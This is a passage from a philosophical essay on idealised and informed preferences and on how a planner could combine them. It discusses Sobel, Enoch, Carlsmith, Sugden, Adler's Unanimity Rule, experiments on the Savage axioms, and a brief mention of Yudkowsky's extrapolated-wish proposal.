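In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel questions whether a fully informed person is possible. He argues that someone who wanted to know which life would be best for her would have to know what each one is like from the inside. She might try to learn this by living them all in turn and remembering them, but some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who has never known anything outside her Amish community has an experience that nobody with memories of a dozen other lives could have.

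Sobel also considers wiping the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. MacAskill's sequence of lives uses a similar device. But each life comes with its own values, so she might judge the same life differently depending on which one she was living. With her memories restored, she would have all these verdicts but would still need a way to weigh them.

Connie Rosati adds, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that what people can appreciate depends on their characters. An idealised version of a person that could appreciate every life might no longer have that person's character, and the person would then have little reason to defer to its advice.

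Fumagalli responds by requiring informed preferences instead of ideal ones. Ideal preferences require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, while informed preferences require accurate information and careful judgement about the options at hand. Ron needs to know about two drugs, not about every life he might lead. This works well for most public decisions, but a planner who copies someone's choices between sequences of billions of lives cannot use it, because those sequences are the options at hand.

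### Why idealise at all

David Enoch raises a different problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We check the time on a working watch because there is a fact about the time, and a working watch is more likely to be right. Someone who believes in independent facts about what is good for people can likewise defend informed preferences as better evidence of those facts. Harsanyi cannot, because he makes a person's preferences the final test of her good. If there is nothing for preferences to get right, it is unclear why informed ones should count for more. Enoch suspects that philosophers add the ideal conditions merely to avoid embarrassing verdicts.

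Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information gives people a more accurate understanding of the things they want. This reply is persuasive in Ron's case. He asks for drug B because he wants to recover, so giving him drug A serves a concern he already has. The same reasoning supports correcting the beliefs behind a bet on the contents of a pillow.

It does not support every correction. Malice can survive full information and perfect logic, so Harsanyi excluded it on the separate ground that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill. Consistency is an intermediate case. The pensioner presumably doesn't want to pay £30 to end up where she started, so she has her own reason to break the cycle, but that reason doesn't determine which preference she should give up.

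### Different procedures for the same person

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and that they may lead to different values. The results might depend on the order in which she hears arguments, how much cleverer she becomes, or whom she talks to. She could ask her ideal self which procedure to trust, but each procedure produces a different ideal self, who might recommend the procedure that produced her. If she chooses a procedure now, she relies on the uninformed judgement that idealisation was meant to replace. Carlsmith still finds it useful to ask what an ideal self would think, but he doubts that the answer removes the need to eventually decide what to value.

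If the procedures disagree, a planner needs a way to combine their rankings even for one person. Three equally reasonable procedures might rank the pension schemes the way Condorcet's three groups ranked their options. A majority vote among the procedures would then produce a cycle.

The planner can act on a correction when all reasonable procedures produce it. They would surely all result in Ron getting drug A. But they might well produce different answers about how patient the worker should be or how much risk Ann should accept, and those attitudes caused the planner the most trouble in earlier cases.

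### The rational agent inside each person

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat departures from standard theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that these economists implicitly picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden writes that this agent is supposed to have some valid way of reasoning that produces preferences that do not depend on context.

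Suppose a customer chooses cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. Even if she knew every fact about nutrition and had unlimited attention, she might still want whichever was in front. If she has made no error of reasoning, correcting for errors will not reveal a stable preference between cake and fruit.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) distinguishes and questions three claims in the critique: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence for them, and that policy should help people choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. Fumagalli argues that the planner can set conditions for which preferences count, such as accurate information and transitivity, without assuming an inner agent or making any claim about how the mind produces those preferences. For example, Bernheim and Rangel's rule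 ranks options without assuming that people's choices reflect a complete set of hidden preferences.

This reply succeeds against the charge of bad psychology. But Bernheim and Rangel can do without an inner agent partly because they leave the cake and the fruit unranked. A planner who wants to use idealisation to rank them has to say what makes one ranking correct, and the obvious answer would have been a hidden preference. Fumagalli accepts that the conditions may only narrow the possible reconstructions of someone's preferences, for instance to a range of prices the person would pay.

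### How far to idealise

Nardo and a critic have debated how far a planner should idealise the people she copies. The critic argues that morality tells us which preferences we should have, and these are presumably rational ones, so how real people choose is irrelevant. If rational preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, a planner who copies a rational person in Harsanyi's lottery will become a utilitarian.

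If the premises are true, the planner's final ranking must be consistent, but they don't determine which consistent ranking she should have. All three repaired rankings of the pension schemes are consistent, and so would be a ranking that put the cruellest policy first. The premise about expected utility is also open to dispute, since Buchak thinks a rational person can be more cautious than it allows. The critic conceded that the axioms are harder to justify if there are no objective moral truths.

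Nardo replied that utilitarians also have to idealise irrational people before they can add up utilities, and that an aggregative planner could use the same idealised people. This is a fair reply to a utilitarian who derives utilities from preferences, but not to one like Ng, who wants to measure happiness. However, if the preferences are not idealised, a preference-based utilitarian cannot start adding, whereas an aggregative planner can still act on them and follow a cycle.

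Nardo also argues that idealisation involves a trade-off. Each step from a realistic human, with all her faults, towards a pure maximiser removes some irrationality but makes the person more alien and gives us less reason to accept her authority. A pure maximiser also lacks the absolute refusals that Nardo values in ordinary people.

The trade-off is larger for some corrections than for others. Telling Ron which drug works changes one belief, and he would probably be grateful. Breaking the pension cycle changes one fairly weak preference. Making someone able to compare every possible life would change nearly everything about her. Yudkowsky used "distance" for a similar idea, how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

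A small change to the person can still have a large effect on the planner who copies her preferences. Suppose idealisation lowers someone's discount rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. Her friends might hardly notice, but in the sequence of 75-year lives, the weight of the eleventh life rises from 0.06 per cent of the first life's to 47 per cent, so the planner can make very different choices.

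### Whether people accept the corrections

One test of a correction's authority is whether people accept it when they see it. The statistician Leonard Savage made the Allais choices when he first saw the problem, then decided they were an error and changed his answer. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether others would do the same. They gave a few dozen students the Allais problem and a similar one, with written arguments for and against Savage's independence axiom. Many students violated the axiom even after reading the case for it, and few of those who had violated it at first changed their minds.

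Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported a more favourable result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). In their laboratory experiment, subjects first said, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. The rules included standard axioms such as transitivity and independence. Subjects then chose between lotteries, and when their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the experimenters showed them the conflict. Subjects could change their choices, give up the rule, or leave the conflict unresolved. Most wanted to follow the axioms, and many revised their choices to fit them. Fumagalli cites this as evidence that people are willing to correct intransitive choices.

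Slovic and Tversky's students read arguments for and against the axiom, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had already endorsed. People in the second situation might revise their choices because they recognise a mistake, or because they don't want to look inconsistent. The first explanation is plausible for transitivity, since some of Tversky's students in 1969 flatly denied that their preferences could be cyclic. Independence is more controversial, and Slovic and Tversky's results suggest that many people violate it on purpose.

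Neither experiment tested changes of plan like those of the worker who saves on Monday and spends on Friday. She might endorse a rule against changing her plans and still break it once she has the money. The experiments also didn't test shared biases, such as a taste for flattery or an insensitivity to the number of birds saved. These biases need not violate any axiom, so the experimenters would have had no conflict to point out.

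Even if everyone agreed to become consistent, the result would depend on how they did it. Of May's 62 students, 17 had a cycle among the three imaginary marriage partners, and so did the majority votes of the whole group. Suppose all 17 reverse the same single preference.

| Preference the 17 students reverse | Their new ranking | Result of the majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | B first, then C, then A |
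| B over C | C, A, B | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| C over A | A, B, C | A first, then B, then C |

In the second row, A beats B by 39 to 23, B beats C by 40 to 22, and C beats A by 33 to 29. All 62 students now have consistent preferences, but the group still has a cycle. The group inherited the original cycle from some of its members, but this one comes entirely from the way their preferences are counted.

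### When ideal advisers disagree

Idealisation would avoid this problem if it led everyone to the same ranking. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that the desires of fully rational people converge, because a real justification is one that other people could also accept. Adler is not convinced. One adviser might prefer Renaissance painting because it fits values she has held since childhood, while another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. Both can know all the facts, including each other's reasons. Similarly, two impartial advisers might disagree about how much prosperity to give up for equality. Adler sees nothing in the ordinary idea of rationality that clearly rules out such disagreements.

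He then asks what follows if moral facts depend on the advisers' rankings. He assumes that each adviser's ranking is transitive, though it may have gaps. The rule for combining the rankings must meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of such rankings.
- It respects agreement: if everyone strictly prefers one option it is better, and if everyone finds it at least as good, it is at least as good.
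- It gives every adviser equal weight.
- It compares two options only by how the advisers rank those two.

Adler proves that only one rule qualifies when there are more than two options. Under this rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every adviser thinks so.

These conditions are close to Arrow's, but the rule escapes Arrow's impossibility because Adler allows the social ranking to be incomplete. As a result, the rule often gives no answer. If three advisers rank the options as Condorcet's voters did, the Unanimity Rule ranks no pair at all. Even among eight billion advisers, one with the opposite preference is enough to leave a pair unranked.

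Ideal advisers would agree about some things. Adler finds it hard to believe that any of them would prefer the torture of 100,000 babies to the torture of none, though he readily accepts that they could rank a physical injury, a serious loss of liberty and a period of suffering in any order. Where disagreement is more limited, majority voting may satisfy the conditions. But Adler shows that the planner is left with the Unanimity Rule again if the planner must treat the same pattern of rankings alike in every situation and enough situations allow every kind of disagreement.

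The planner could drop the last of the four conditions and use scores, but then adding or removing an option can change the winner, as it did with May's students. She could also add up the strengths of the advisers' preferences, as Harsanyi would. That requires a common scale for different people's preferences, which idealising each person separately does not provide.

Yudkowsky's proposal takes account of how strong people's wishes are, and it does not require complete agreement. He wanted it to be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to block an action than to bring one about, as a precaution against errors in the extrapolation. Where the wishes conflict, the AI would do nothing, even if most of those people would have preferred it to act.
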